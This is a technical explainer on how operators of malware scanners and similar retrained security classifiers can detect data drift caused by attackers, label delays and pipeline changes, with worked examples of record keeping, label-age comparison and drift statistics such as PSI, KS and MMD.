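# Detecting data drift in learning systems that are retrained under attack

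## Why a system under attack has to watch its own data

Data drift is change over time in the data that a machine learning system receives and learns from. Every system that runs for long has some drift, because customers come and go and software vendors release new versions. Malware scanners, spam filters and jailbreak detectors (which look for prompts written to get a language model past its safety rules) also have drift caused by people who want them to fail. Their operators respond by retraining on recent data, and the attackers then adapt to the new model.

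An operator in this position needs to know when the data has changed and, if possible, who changed it. Watching the system's accuracy, the obvious method, works badly, mostly because of how these systems get their labels.

### The retraining loop

The retraining loop is the cycle in which a system collects data, labels it, trains and deploys a new model, and then faces the attackers' response. All the worked examples use the same invented scanner, with deliberately round numbers. It receives 1,000,000 files a week, about 50,000 (5%) of them malicious, and its operator retrains it every week on the last 12 weeks of files.

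Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) describe a real system with the same weekly schedule in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*. They trained a new model each week and tested it on the following week's files, using 1.1 million files that people submitted between January 2012 and June 2014 to VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on each upload. The data is old, but the paper explains the labelling step in detail, and much of the trouble starts there.

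An attacker can change the mix of incoming files at the first stage, collection, without access to the operator's machines, because the hypothetical scanner accepts files from anyone. One person who uploads 10,000 variants of a single program raises the scanner's weekly count of malicious files by a fifth.

Next the operator labels the files. Nobody can inspect a million files a week by hand, so most labels come from other sources. Miller and colleagues' system labelled a file malicious if the antivirus vendors agreed that it was, or if the current model gave it a high enough score. Experts reviewed a small number of the remaining files, and the rest went into the training set as benign. Under that rule, malware that gets past the vendors, the model and the reviewers is labelled benign, even if its author never tampers with the labelling system.

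Training then fits a new model to those files and labels. An outsider can rarely interfere with this step directly, but doesn't need to, because the model learns from whatever was collected and labelled. A file that reaches the invented scanner this week stays in the training set for 12 weeks, so one bad batch of labels affects 12 models in a row.

Once a model is deployed, attackers can test it. *Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that malware developers often submit early versions of their programs to public tools such as VirusTotal, read the results, and revise the code until nothing detects it. The revised program then appears in the model's new data, and the cycle repeats. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) describes this as a reactive arms race, in which at each step the adversary analyses the current defences and develops an attack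 to overcome them.

These two facts fit together uncomfortably. VirusTotal results supplied most of the labels in Miller and colleagues' system, and VirusTotal is also where malware developers rehearse. A developer who works on a file until every vendor passes it has, with the same effort, worked on the label that such a system would give it. (This is an inference from how the two things operate, and no documented campaign stands behind it.)

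### Evasion and poisoning

Evasion means changing malicious inputs so that the deployed model lets them through. Poisoning means placing data or labels in the training set so that the next model makes errors. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning from NIST, the US standards institute (2025), likewise places evasion at the deployment stage and poisoning at the training stage. It also separates poisoning in which the attacker controls the labels from "clean-label" poisoning, in which the attacker supplies the samples and the defender's own process labels them.

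Evasion and poisoning are separate attacks when an operator trains a model only once, but retraining can turn evasion into poisoning. Suppose that 2,000 of the hypothetical scanner's 50,000 weekly malicious files evade detection and enter the training set as benign. After 12 weeks, the set holds 24,000 such files, or 4% of all the malware in it. If those files share a trait that few benign programs have, the model will learn to treat the trait as a sign of safety. The next campaign with that trait will then evade detection more easily, whether or not the attacker planned this.

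Attacker-induced shift is data drift that someone causes by trying to get past a model or corrupt its training. Some attackers may well plan this drift. Baqazi's *Approaches to Adversarial Drift*, a set of lecture slides on a 2013 paper of nearly the same name, describes adversarial drift as covering both changes that evade the classifier now and changes that make later evasion easier.

### Four ways the distribution can change

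Write X for what the system records about an input and Y for its correct label. The joint distribution P(X,Y) gives the frequency of every combination of the two, and it factors in two ways:

P(X,Y) = P(Y) × P(X given Y) = P(X) × P(Y given X)

Data drift is any change between two periods in P(X,Y), the joint distribution of input features X and labels Y. It can appear as a change in any of four terms. P(Y) is the share of malicious and benign items. P(X given Y) is what malicious and benign items each look like. P(X) is the mix of inputs regardless of label. P(Y given X) is the chance that an input with given features is malicious.

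To see how they differ, let X be a single feature that records whether a file's author compressed it with a particular packer, a tool that shrinks a program and hides its contents. Suppose 40% of malicious files and 1% of benign files are packed this way. In an ordinary week, that makes 20,000 malicious and 9,500 benign packed files.

| What happens at the invented scanner | Packed files | Malicious among them | Share malicious | All malicious files |
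|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary week | 29,500 | 20,000 | 67.8% | 50,000 |
| P(Y) changes: attackers send twice as much of the same malware | 49,000 | 40,000 | 81.6% | 100,000 |
| P(X given Y) changes: malware authors mostly drop the packer, and only 10% of malicious files use it | 14,500 | 5,000 | 34.5% | 50,000 |
| P(X) changes: a new customer doubles the number of packed files, with the same risk per file | 59,000 | 40,000 | 67.8% | about 69,000 |
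| P(Y given X) changes: the operator decides that 3,000 packed advertising bundles now count as malware | 29,500 | 23,000 | 78.0% | 53,000 |

(The weekly total stays at 1,000,000 in every row.)

A crude scanner that flags every packed file could go from catching 40% of malware to catching 10% when malware authors stop using the packer. Its weekly alerts would fall from 29,500 to 14,500, which would look like a drop in malware even though there is as much as before.

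The share of packed files that are malicious also shifts in three of the four changes, although the correct label changes only for the reclassified advertising bundles. When attackers abandon a packer, the remaining packed files are less likely to be malicious, but no individual file has turned from malicious to benign. A model uses only a file's features, which don't fully determine whether the file is malicious, so P(Y given X) can shift even when the definition of malware stays the same.

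Strictly, concept drift is data drift in which the correct label for a given input changes, as with the advertising bundles, but security papers tend to use the term for all data drift. Saul and colleagues define it as any change over time in the distribution of the target data, and *Tracking Concept Drift in Malware Families* (Singh, Walenstein and Lakhotia, 2012) applies it to changes in the features of malware.

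Attackers most directly control what malicious inputs look like and how many arrive. Benign data also changes, but for other reasons. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026), which covers more than a decade of Android apps, starts from the observation that benign and malicious apps both change in structure and behaviour.

### Why future data does not match training data

Training picks a model that makes few errors on past data. We expect it to make few errors on future data because we assume that examples are independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.), so future data comes from the same P(X,Y). The model's error rate at time t is the probability that it will be wrong on an example drawn from P(X,Y) at time t. Training lowers this rate for the old distribution. If the distribution changes, the cases the model gets wrong can go from rare to common even if the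 model stays the same.

The i.i.d. assumption is close enough to true in many applications. Miller and colleagues note that pronunciations and letter shapes stay fairly constant in speech and text recognition, but they reject the assumption outright for malware, which changes to fool detectors. Jailbreak detectors must also keep working as attacks change, according to *JailbreaksOverTime* (2025), which adds that users may share promising jailbreaks on social platforms, so a successful one can spread from its discoverer to many other people.

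Saul and colleagues measured how a malware classifier's performance changed over time on a public set of Windows programs. They trained a conventional classifier on data from September 2019 and tested it on each month up to September 2020. It used static features, which can be read from a file without running it. After a year, its F1 score (the harmonic mean of the share of malware caught and the share of alerts that are correct) had fallen from 0.975 to 0.91. Averaged over all months, the classifier caught 95.8% of malware with monthly updates and 93.6% without them.

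Their own system, Trident, adds rules about what a program does when it runs, and its F1 was still 0.975 after the same year without retraining. Attackers can easily repack a file, but changing its behaviour may defeat its purpose, so a better choice of features can slow the decay. This does not prove that retraining is unnecessary, because the malware in the test dates from 2019 and 2020, and its writers had never encountered Trident. A recorded dataset reflects how attackers reacted to the detectors in use at the time, but not how they would react to the detector being tested.

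### Drift as a reaction to the classifier

That catch is close to the central claim of *Approaches to adversarial drift* (Kantchelian, Afroz and colleagues, 2013), as described in *Handling Adversarial Concept Drift in Streaming Data* (Sethi and Kantardzic, 2018). On this account, adversarial drift is a special type of drift because it depends on the deployed classifier. Attackers learn how the current model behaves and then move away from whatever it catches, so deploying a different model leads to different drift. Only part of the drift in security data has this cause. The new customer with many packed files, for example, was not reacting to the classifier.

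*A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning* (Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this dependence with a toy example. An input has two yes-or-no features. The legitimate training example is (1,1) and the malicious one is (0,0). If the model accepts any input with at least one 1, an attacker can evade it with (1,0), (0,1) or (1,1). The defender can recover from (1,0) by retraining the model to require the second feature, and from (0,1) by requiring the first. Retraining doesn't help against (1,1), because the attack looks exactly like legitimate data. Kantchelian and colleagues named this outcome data nullification. To recover from it, the defender has to find new features and collect new data.

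Now suppose the model requires both features to equal 1. Evasion becomes harder, but the only input that succeeds is (1,1), which retraining cannot fix because it is identical to the legitimate example. With ten features instead of two, a random probe gets past this strict model once in 1,024 tries, and every success matches the legitimate example exactly. A model that checks only one feature lets through half of all random probes, but only one in 512 of those matches the legitimate example. These figures are only illustrative, since real data has more than one legitimate example and real attackers do better than random guessing. But they show that the operator's choice of model partly determines what next month's attacks look like and how visible they are.

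Automatic retraining is therefore not enough. According to Sethi and Kantardzic, the 2013 position was that a useful system has to evolve over time and involve human experts in more than designing features and supplying labels. Sethi and colleagues report that the proposals included isolating individual malicious campaigns and combining blacklists and whitelists with a separate classifier for each class of malicious activity. For an operator, this means someone has to keep deciding which files belong in the training set and which labels to trust.

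Miller and colleagues, who include seven of the nine people who wrote the 2013 paper, built a system whose results give an idea of how much expert review improves detection. Without reviewers, the system caught 72% of malware at a false positive rate of 0.5%, which means it wrongly flagged one benign file in 200. It caught 77% with 10 reviews a day and 89% with 80. However, the experimenters simulated the reviews by revealing the label that antivirus vendors had settled on at least eight months after a file appeared. When the simulated reviewers had a 90% true positive rate and a 5% false positive rate, detection fell from 89% to 82%.

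### Why accuracy makes a poor alarm

Measuring a model's accuracy requires correct labels, which in security arrive late. Miller and colleagues cite a study in which antivirus products detected 66% of malware within 24 hours, 72% within a week and 93% within a month. In their own data, 29.6% of files scanned more than once gained at least five vendor detections between the first scan and the last, while 0.25% lost that many. Most errors in early labels are therefore malware labeled as benign.

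At the one-week rate, vendors would have labelled 36,000 of the invented scanner's 50,000 malicious files as malicious. Suppose the scanner actually catches 45,000 of the 50,000, a detection rate of 90%, and raises no false alarms. Files that are hard for one detector tend to be hard for others, so suppose also that the vendors missed 4,000 of the 5,000 files the scanner missed. Measured against the one-week labels, the scanner caught 35,000 of 36,000, or 97.2%. It also appears to have raised 10,000 false alarms, but these are all malicious files that the vendors had not yet labelled.

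Then a new technique lets 5,000 malicious files evade both the scanner and the vendors, which had both been catching them. True detection falls from 90% to 80%. Measured detection falls only from 97.2% to 96.8%, because the evading files are now missing from both the list of known malware and the list of alerts. That drop is too small to trigger an alarm at any sensible threshold.

If the operator waits a month for better labels, the scanner will have been retrained four more times, and the score will describe a model no longer in use. A trial run on old files with mature labels has a different problem: it overstates detection, because the model learns from information that nobody had when the files appeared. Miller and colleagues found that training on labels from well after the files appeared raised measured detection from 72% to 91% at the same false positive rate.

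Paying experts to label a random sample avoids the vendors' blind spots, provided that the experts are right, but the sample would contain too little malware to measure the detection rate precisely. Eighty reviews a day make 560 a week, and if 5% of the files are malicious, about 28 of those reviewed would be malware. With 28 cases, an estimated detection rate of 90% has a margin of error of roughly 11 percentage points either way, which is too wide to reliably detect the drop from 90% to 80%.

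Attackers can also manipulate the labels. NIST lists control over part of the training labels among an attacker's possible capabilities. A spammer can gain this control without a break-in by using accounts at a mail provider to mark his own messages as legitimate. If the provider learns from such reports, the spammer has supplied both the data and the labels. Any accuracy figure the provider computes from those reports then goes up as the filter gets worse.

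The operator does have the full week's inputs and the model's scores for them immediately. An aggregate statistic, which is a number or short table that summarises many records, can cover all 1,000,000 files without waiting for labels. In the packer example, the fall from 29,500 packed files to 14,500 would have been visible within the week. But Sethi and Kantardzic point out that statistics on unlabelled data respond to any change, harmful or not, and that each false alarm takes up expert time and reduces the operator's trust in the monitoring.

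## Keep records that can be compared across time

Aggregate statistics sometimes show changes that never happened. One week can seem to contain less malware than another because vendors have had less time to label its samples, and a packer can seem to spread because somebody updated the program that recognises packers. To rule out such errors, an operator has to record when and how each value was produced from the start, because this is hard to reconstruct later.

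### What to store for each item

| Field | What to store | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival time | When the item reached the operator, on the operator's own clock | Places the item in the right week |
| Source | The customer, data feed, app market or upload form | Shows whether the mix of senders changed |
| Content | The raw item or at least its hash, and an identifier for its group of near-copies | Allows new features and a count of repeats |
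| Features | The values and the version of the extractor | Separates new data from new software |
| Labels | Every label, with its date and origin | Allows comparison between labels of the same age |
| Score | The model's score, the model version and the action that followed | Separates new data from a new model |
| Training route | How the item entered the training set, and with which label | Lets the operator find and remove a bad batch |

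(A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. The action matters because a file that the scanner blocks may never get an independent label.)

Labels belong in a separate table to which the operator only adds rows, because overwriting an old label destroys the record of what the operator knew when it trained a particular model. Each row should record both the label's date and its origin. For example, the system of Miller and colleagues labeled leftover files benign by default, so the origin of those labels should be recorded as "default". The reviewers in that system saw only the highest-scoring of the files still in doubt, so the share of malware among reviewed files is a poor guide to the share among all files.

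Where data comes from can matter more than when it was collected. In *Beyond the TESSERACT*, Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) collected 30,000 Android apps from Google Play and 30,000 from other markets, with half of each set malicious. One classifier reached an F1 score of 0.81 when they trained and tested it on Google Play apps, but the same kind of model scored 0.26 on apps from the other markets. They did not order these apps by date, so the drop reflects where the apps came from. A scanning service that signs up a large customer with unfamiliar software could see a similar drop in a week when attackers did nothing new.

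### How labels change after the fact

Much of the evidence on label change comes from VirusTotal, where users can request a new scan of an old file. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines*, followed 14,423 Windows programs that users first submitted on 31 August 2018. They chose the files so that about half had at least one detection on the first day, then requested a scan of each file daily for 13 months. Because the files stayed the same, any difference between scans was a change in the labels.

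The 65 engines in the study, each one vendor's scanning program, changed their verdicts 2,571,809 times. About 68% of these changes were glitches, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Two-thirds of all changes coincided with an update to the engine. Another 15% came from engines whose version and update date had stayed the same, and Zhu and colleagues had no good explanation for those. On one day, CrowdStrike's engine briefly changed its verdict on 3,739 files, a quarter of the collection.

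The effect on the final label depends on how the operator combines the verdicts. When one detection was enough to label a file malicious, 41.6% of the files had both labels at some point in the study. When the rule required two detections, 3.1% did. The figure stayed below 10% for thresholds from 2 to 31 and reached 45% at a threshold of 50. Zhu and colleagues warn that a stable label can still be wrong, but a threshold of one is a bad choice for comparing data across weeks.

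Waiting doesn't fully solve the problem. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) cites research suggesting that antivirus labels may take 20 or 30 days to settle. But in Zhu and colleagues' data, by day 50 all 65 engines had reached their last verdict on only 9.4% of the files. The combined label can settle much sooner, because most rules give a file the same label at 10 detections as at 20.

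The date of a label is also easy to get wrong. VirusTotal first looks for a file's hash among its stored results and sends the file to the engines only if it finds no match, as *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025) explains. *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time* (2022) uses 25.1 million reports from queries made between December 2015 and May 2016, but some of the scans in those reports dated from May 2006. An operator should therefore store the scan date as the label date and request a new scan when it needs a current verdict. Reports also include each engine's version and last update, according to *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025). An operator that stores those two fields can trace a jump in detections to an engine update.

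VirusTotal also adds and removes engines. Nine joined and four left while Zhu and colleagues were collecting data. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) compares July and November 2019 reports on ten malicious apps. For two of the apps, the November reports were missing scanners that had correctly detected them. Miller and colleagues limited this problem by counting only the 32 vendors, out of 80 in their data, that were present in at least 97% of scans.

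Sometimes the operator changes the labels by changing the labeling rule. In *LAMDA* (2025), a collection of Android apps for studying drift, raising the threshold for malware from 4 detections to 10 removes 58% of the malware. The same proportion would cut the invented scanner's weekly count from 50,000 to 21,000. A rule can also leave files without a label. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public malware dataset, counts a file as malicious if at least five unrelated antivirus products detect it, and as benign if none do on a rescan at least 30 days after its first submission. Files with one to four detections get neither label. An operator should keep and count these files, since a new kind of malware may well spend its first weeks among them. Storing each antivirus product's verdict as well as the final label lets the operator apply today's rule to every past week.

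Labels assigned by the model can change when the model is retrained. Suppose 3,000 of the scanner's weekly malicious labels rest only on a high score from the current model. If the next model scores those files just below the cut-off, their labels change to benign, and the malicious share falls from 5.0% to 4.7% even though the files are the same. An operator who records which model version produced these labels can leave them out of the comparison.

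### Compare weeks at equal label age

Label age is the time between an item's arrival and the date of the label the operator uses for it. Items tend to be labeled malicious more often as label age increases, because vendors learn to detect malicious items they missed at first.

Until now, 5% has been the true share of malware at the invented scanner. For this example, let it be the share of files with a malicious label on the day they arrive. Late verdicts raise the share to 5.6% after four weeks. Suppose that every week is exactly alike, and that the operator saves the result at each date:

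| Arrival week | Labels as of week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 5.5% | 5.6% |
| 2 | | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% | 5.5% |
| 3 | | | 5.0% | 5.3% | 5.4% |
| 4 | | | | 5.0% | 5.3% |
| 5 | | | | | 5.0% |

An analyst who queries the database in week 5 gets the last column, in which the malicious share falls steadily from 5.6% to 5.0%. This fall is not real, because the share is the same for every arrival week when labels of the same age are compared. These lie along the diagonals, where the share is 5.0% on the first day and 5.3% a week later.

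The same mistake can hide a real attack. If attackers send more malware in week 5 and the first-day share rises to 5.4%, a comparison with week 1's mature labels shows a fall of 0.2 points, although comparing labels of the same age would show a rise of 0.4 points.

The table only works if the operator rescans files on a schedule. Otherwise the files that people happen to resubmit get new labels, and the rest keep their first-day verdicts. Without regular rescans, Miller and colleagues could not tell what a file's label should have been in week 5 if its scan was benign in week 1 and malicious in week 10. Rescanning a million files several times may be impractical, but a random sample of 100,000 would still give the malicious share to within about 0.14 percentage points.

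Comparing labels of equal age also assumes that vendors work at a constant speed. If a new technique gets past them for a few weeks, the first-day share might stay at 5.0% while the four-week share climbs to 6.2%. A comparison of first-day labels would not show this change, so the operator should track at least two ages. If the growth in the share between those ages doubles from 0.6 points to 1.2, either the vendors have slowed down or the malware has become harder to recognise.

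### What waiting for labels costs

Older labels are better, but an operator who waits for them detects drift and retrains later. Botacin and Gomes simulated the effect of this delay in *Towards more realistic evaluations*, using DREBIN, a widely used set of Android apps. They ordered the apps by the date on which VirusTotal first saw them and fed them to a classifier in 250 batches of 500. A drift detector is a rule for deciding, from statistics on different periods, whether to raise an alarm. The experiment used two, DDM and EDDM, which compared the classifier's answers with the correct labels, and an alarm triggered retraining. Botacin and Gomes measured exposure, which counts each malicious app once for every batch that passes while the classifier still misses it.

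Botacin and Gomes found that retraining roughly halved exposure when labels were available immediately. When they delayed the labels, exposure rose by 50% after a delay of 81 batches with DDM and 61 batches with EDDM. With longer delays, the system did no better than one without drift detection.

They also simulated a labelling queue with limited capacity. When the queue could handle only 80% of each batch, exposure was about the same as with a delay of 21 batches. At 50% capacity, the equivalent delay was 51 batches. Even a small shortfall has a large effect because the backlog keeps growing.

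Provisional labels from a second model helped a queue that could handle 70% of each batch do about as well as one with full capacity, although at 10% capacity the equivalent delay was still 71 batches. The second model needed regular retraining to keep its labels from getting worse. An operator who uses provisional labels should store each final verdict as a new row to keep the two separate.

The size of these effects doesn't carry over directly to a real system. Batches don't correspond to days, a delay of 81 batches covers a third of the dataset, and exposure is designed to penalise longer misses more. However, Miller and colleagues also found that delayed labels reduced detection when they used real dates. At a false positive rate of 1%, their system detected 76% of malware when it trained on the labels available at the time. Revealing the mature labels four weeks after a file appeared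 raised this to 80%, and revealing them after one week raised it to 84%. These are upper estimates of what frequent rescanning can achieve, since some malware stays undetected for much longer. For monitoring, it makes sense to use first-day labels for an early warning and older labels to check it.

### Wrong dates and repeated files

A file can have several dates, and they are not interchangeable. Chow and colleagues compared the Google Play publication dates of about 430,000 apps from 2021 to 2023 with the dates on which VirusTotal first recorded them. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical timing, the yearly averages were between 0.13 and 0.23. For malware from 2023, the VirusTotal dates matched the publication dates no better than random later dates did.

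Dates inside the file are worse, because whoever builds the file can set them. Chow and colleagues rebuilt a dataset of apps with internal dates from 2014 to 2018 by applying the same selection rules to two versions of AndroZoo, a large app archive, one as it stood in 2019 and the other as it stood in 2025. In the 2025 version, more of the malware dated 2017 and 2018 belonged to families already present in 2014, because files with old dates had kept arriving.

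This is a serious problem for a reference window, the past period against which an operator compares new data. If the files' internal dates define the window, its contents can change long after it should have closed, and an attacker could add files to it by backdating them. Operators can avoid this by using their own record of when each file arrived. Arrival times can still be misleading when someone uploads an archive of old files all at once, which is another reason to record the source.

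Repeated files distort windows in a different way. Suppose someone submits one malicious file 40,000 times in a week. The scanner now receives 1,040,000 files, and the malicious share rises from 5.0% to 8.7%. If the operator counts each distinct file once, the share stays at 5.0%. Counting submissions measures how much malware arrived, while counting distinct files measures how varied it was. Miller and colleagues kept resubmissions so that their data would reflect how often people submitted each file. An operator can use either count or both, as long as it treats both windows the same way. Deleting files that appeared in an earlier week is riskier, because old malware that returns would disappear from the current data.

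Hashes catch only exact copies, since changing one byte produces a new hash. *From Attachments to SEO* (2023) examines clickbait PDFs, which lure readers into clicking a link, and compares how many engines flag them with and without the two largest clusters of similar files. Without those clusters, the detection counts of malicious and benign PDFs overlapped heavily, so the clusters had made malicious PDFs look much easier to distinguish from benign ones than most of them were.

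### When the feature extractor changes

Suppose an update lets the scanner's packer-recognition tool detect a packer that it previously missed and that 2% of benign programs use. The weekly count of packed files would rise from 29,500 to 48,500. In the earlier packer example, the count rose to 49,000 because attackers sent twice as much malware, so the operator could not tell the two events apart from the total alone.

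If the operator has kept the raw files, it can run the new extractor on the reference window and compare the two periods again. Ceschin and colleagues distinguish raw data from attributes (selected information about an item) and features (the values a model takes as input). An operator that stores only features cannot recompute them with a new extractor. If cost or privacy law rules out keeping raw files, the operator can run the old and new extractors on the same incoming files for a few weeks before switching. Any difference between their results must come from the software.

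Errors in reading labels can have the same effect. Yang, Ciptadi and colleagues found in *BODMAS* that the public Ember dataset had a popular malware family called "high", with 8,417 members. The name apparently came from a program that misread the VirusTotal verdict "Malicious (High Confidence)". Correcting that program would remove the whole family from the labels at once.

Missing features need the same care. The data that Miller and colleagues used contain fewer files for about the first 200 days because fewer files had results from a sandbox (a closed environment in which a program runs under observation), not because people submitted fewer. Their system also gave missing values their own category, so a sandbox failure produces a rise in missing values. Without that category, the failure might look as if programs had stopped using the network.

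## Choose the statistics

Once two windows are comparable, the operator needs numbers that show how they differ. Plain counts and shares come first because they are easy to read and often point to the cause. Distances between distributions then condense many counts into one number, but each kind of distance misses some differences.

### Counts, means and shares

For every window, the operator should record the number of files and of distinct files, the share of missing values in each feature, the mean and several quantiles of each numerical feature, the share of each category, and the share of files labeled malicious at two label ages.

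Shares should be reported with counts, because a change in one group's count changes every group's share. Suppose the invented scanner sorts a million files by size: 50% are under 1 MB, 30% are between 1 and 5 MB, 15% are between 5 and 20 MB, and 5% are larger. If 100,000 more files over 20 MB arrive, the shares become 45.5%, 27.3%, 13.6% and 13.6%.

An analyst needs quantiles as well as means for a similar reason. If someone adds 500 MB of filler to 1% of the files, the mean size rises by 5 MB while the median hardly moves. The 99.5th percentile jumps, so the analyst can see that a few files changed a lot. A mean can also stay the same while the data changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes this problem in credit scoring, where lenders predict who will fail to repay. If one attribute shifts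 towards higher risk and another towards lower, the average predicted risk can stay the same, and an analyst who looks only at the average will miss both shifts.

### Distances between two sets of shares

Let qᵢ be the share of category i in the reference window and pᵢ its share in the current window. In the worked example, the shares of the four size bands change from 50, 30, 15 and 5% to 45, 30, 15 and 10%. The scanner still receives a million files, but 50,000 more of them are over 20 MB and 50,000 fewer are under 1 MB.

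Total variation is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ| = ½ (0.05 + 0 + 0 + 0.05) = 0.05

Total variation is the smallest share of files that would have to change category to turn one window into the other. It runs from 0 to 1. du Pisanie and colleagues recommend its complement, the overlap Σ min(pᵢ, qᵢ), because it is easy to explain. Here, the two distributions overlap by 95%. Total variation does not account for how large a category was initially, so growth from 5% to 10% counts the same as growth from 50% to 55%.

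The largest single-category difference, max |pᵢ − qᵢ|, is also 0.05 here. It suits an operator who wants to guarantee that no category has moved by more than a stated amount, but it can stay small when a change is spread over many categories. If a hundred categories hold 1% each, and half of them grow to 1.5% while the others shrink to 0.5%, the largest difference is 0.005 and total variation is 0.25.

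Dividing each difference by qᵢ gives the relative change, which is 100% for the files over 20 MB. du Pisanie and colleagues warn that this measure is too sensitive when there are many small groups. For example, the relative change is also 100% for a category that grows from 10 files a week to 20.

The population stability index (PSI) combines absolute and relative change:

PSI = Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ) ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

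The smallest files contribute −0.05 × ln(0.9), or 0.005, and the largest contribute 0.05 × ln(2), or 0.035, for a total of about 0.040. Statisticians call this quantity the Jeffreys divergence, and malware papers usually use that name.

PSI depends on how the analyst draws the categories, as Tom (2022) points out in *Measures Of Population Stability and Instability*. Merging the two upper size bands in the example cuts PSI from 0.040 to 0.016, because growth from 20% to 25% is proportionally much smaller than a doubling. PSI also becomes infinite when a category is empty in one window, which happens whenever a new packer appears. Analysts often substitute a tiny share for the zero, but PSI then depends on the substitute. A new packer with 1% of files contributes 0.046 to PSI if the substitute is 0.01%, and 0.092 if it is 0.0001%.

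Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids the infinity by comparing each window with the average of the two, mᵢ = ½ (pᵢ + qᵢ):

JS = ½ Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / mᵢ) + ½ Σ qᵢ ln(qᵢ / mᵢ)

The averages in the example are 47.5, 30, 15 and 7.5%, and the Jensen–Shannon divergence is about 0.0049 nats (natural-log units). Its maximum is ln(2), or 0.693, when the two windows have no category in common. For small changes, it is close to one-eighth of PSI, so a cut-off for one can't be used for the other. Some software, including SciPy, returns the square root, which would be 0.070 here.

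### Where the 0.1 convention comes from

Many monitoring guides treat a PSI below 0.1 as no meaningful change. The PSI in the example is below that threshold, although the number of files over 20 MB doubled.

*The Population Resemblance Statistic* (Potgieter, Van Zyl and colleagues, 2023) traces the name and cut-offs of the population stability index to a 1994 text on credit scoring by Lewis. In his example, a value below 0.10 meant that a lender's applicants were similar enough to those used to build its scoring model. A value between 0.10 and 0.25 called for investigation, and a higher value suggested that the lender might have to rebuild the model. The paper calls the cut-offs arbitrary because Lewis tied them neither to a defined size of change nor to the number of records. *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index* (Yurdakul, 2018) also notes that people use them without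 reference to error rates.

Lewis was asking whether a whole population still resembled an earlier one, but an operator under attack often cares about a small part of the population. If the malicious share at the invented scanner doubles from 5% to 10%, PSI is 0.037. The share would have to reach about 14% for PSI to exceed 0.1. Any category that starts below about 12% can double without raising PSI above 0.1, provided the other categories shrink in proportion.

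Potgieter and colleagues propose a different statistic, Σ (pᵢ − qᵢ)² / qᵢ, with cut-offs that depend on the number of records and categories. In the example it equals 0.055, and 0.050 of that comes from the doubled category.

### Numerical features

An analyst can compare numerical values without dividing them into bands. Let F(x) be the share of values at or below x. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is the largest gap between the two windows' versions of F:

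KS = max |F_current(x) − F_reference(x)|

KS computed from the four bands alone is 0.05, because the cumulative shares are 50, 80, 95 and 100% in the reference window and 45, 75, 90 and 100% in the current one.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) statistic is calculated over ordered values, so for categories with no natural order, the result depends on how the analyst lists them. Suppose the shares of four file types change by +5, −5, +5 and −5 percentage points. KS is 0.05 if the analyst lists them in that order and 0.10 if the two that grew come first. Total variation is 0.10 in any order, so it is the better choice for file types, packers and countries.

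KS also ignores how far values move. When 1% of files gain 500 MB of filler, KS is at most 0.01. Wasserstein distance does register the distance, because it is the whole area between the two curves:

W = ∫ |F_current(x) − F_reference(x)| dx

Wasserstein distance is the average distance that values must travel to turn one distribution into the other, so the filler produces a value of 5 MB. If adjacent size bands count as one step apart, the worked example gives 0.15, since 5% of files moved three steps. If those files had come from the neighbouring band, Wasserstein distance would have been 0.05 and total variation would have stayed the same.

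Wasserstein distance depends on units. A file's size in bytes would outweigh its number of sections in any average over features, so the analyst has to put features on a common scale first. A few extreme values can also dominate the result.

The choice of statistic matters less for a yes-or-no feature coded as 0 and 1, because total variation, KS and Wasserstein distance all equal the absolute difference between the shares of 1s in the two samples.

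### Changes that no single feature shows

All these measures can be zero for every feature even when the relationship between features changes. Suppose half of one customer's files are packed and half are digitally signed. In the reference window the two traits are unrelated, so each of the four combinations makes up 25% of files. In the current window, every packed file is signed and no other file is. The share of packed files is still 50%, and so is the share of signed files, so any statistic computed on one feature at a time shows no change.

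With two yes-or-no features, the analyst can count the four combinations, and the total variation distance is 0.5. Fifty such features have more than a quadrillion combinations, which is too many to count.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) works instead with the similarity between pairs of files. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, use a common similarity function, or kernel, k(a,b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / σ), which is 1 for identical files and falls towards 0 as their features move apart. Writing x for files in the reference window and y for files in the current one:

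MMD² = average k(x,x′) + average k(y,y′) − 2 × average k(x,y)

If both windows come from the same distribution, files are as similar to those in the other window as to those in their own, and the terms cancel. In the signature example, with σ set to 1, the average similarity is 0.468 within the reference window, 0.568 within the current window and 0.468 between them. MMD² is therefore 0.10, which reflects the new link between packing and signing.

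The result depends on σ. If it is far too small, every file resembles only itself, and if it is far too large, all files look alike. Berruz Chungata and colleagues set it to the median distance between pairs. They also note that the way an analyst represents the files can change the outcome of the test. (MMD is expensive too, since a million files form about 500 billion pairs.)

The classifier two-sample test checks whether a classifier can tell current files from reference files. The analyst labels reference files 0 and current files 1, trains a classifier to predict the label, and tests it on files left out of training. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) does this with a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and reports the area under the ROC curve (AUC). The AUC is the chance that the classifier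 gives a randomly chosen current file a higher score than a randomly chosen reference file, counting ties as half. A value near 0.5 means the classifier found no difference.

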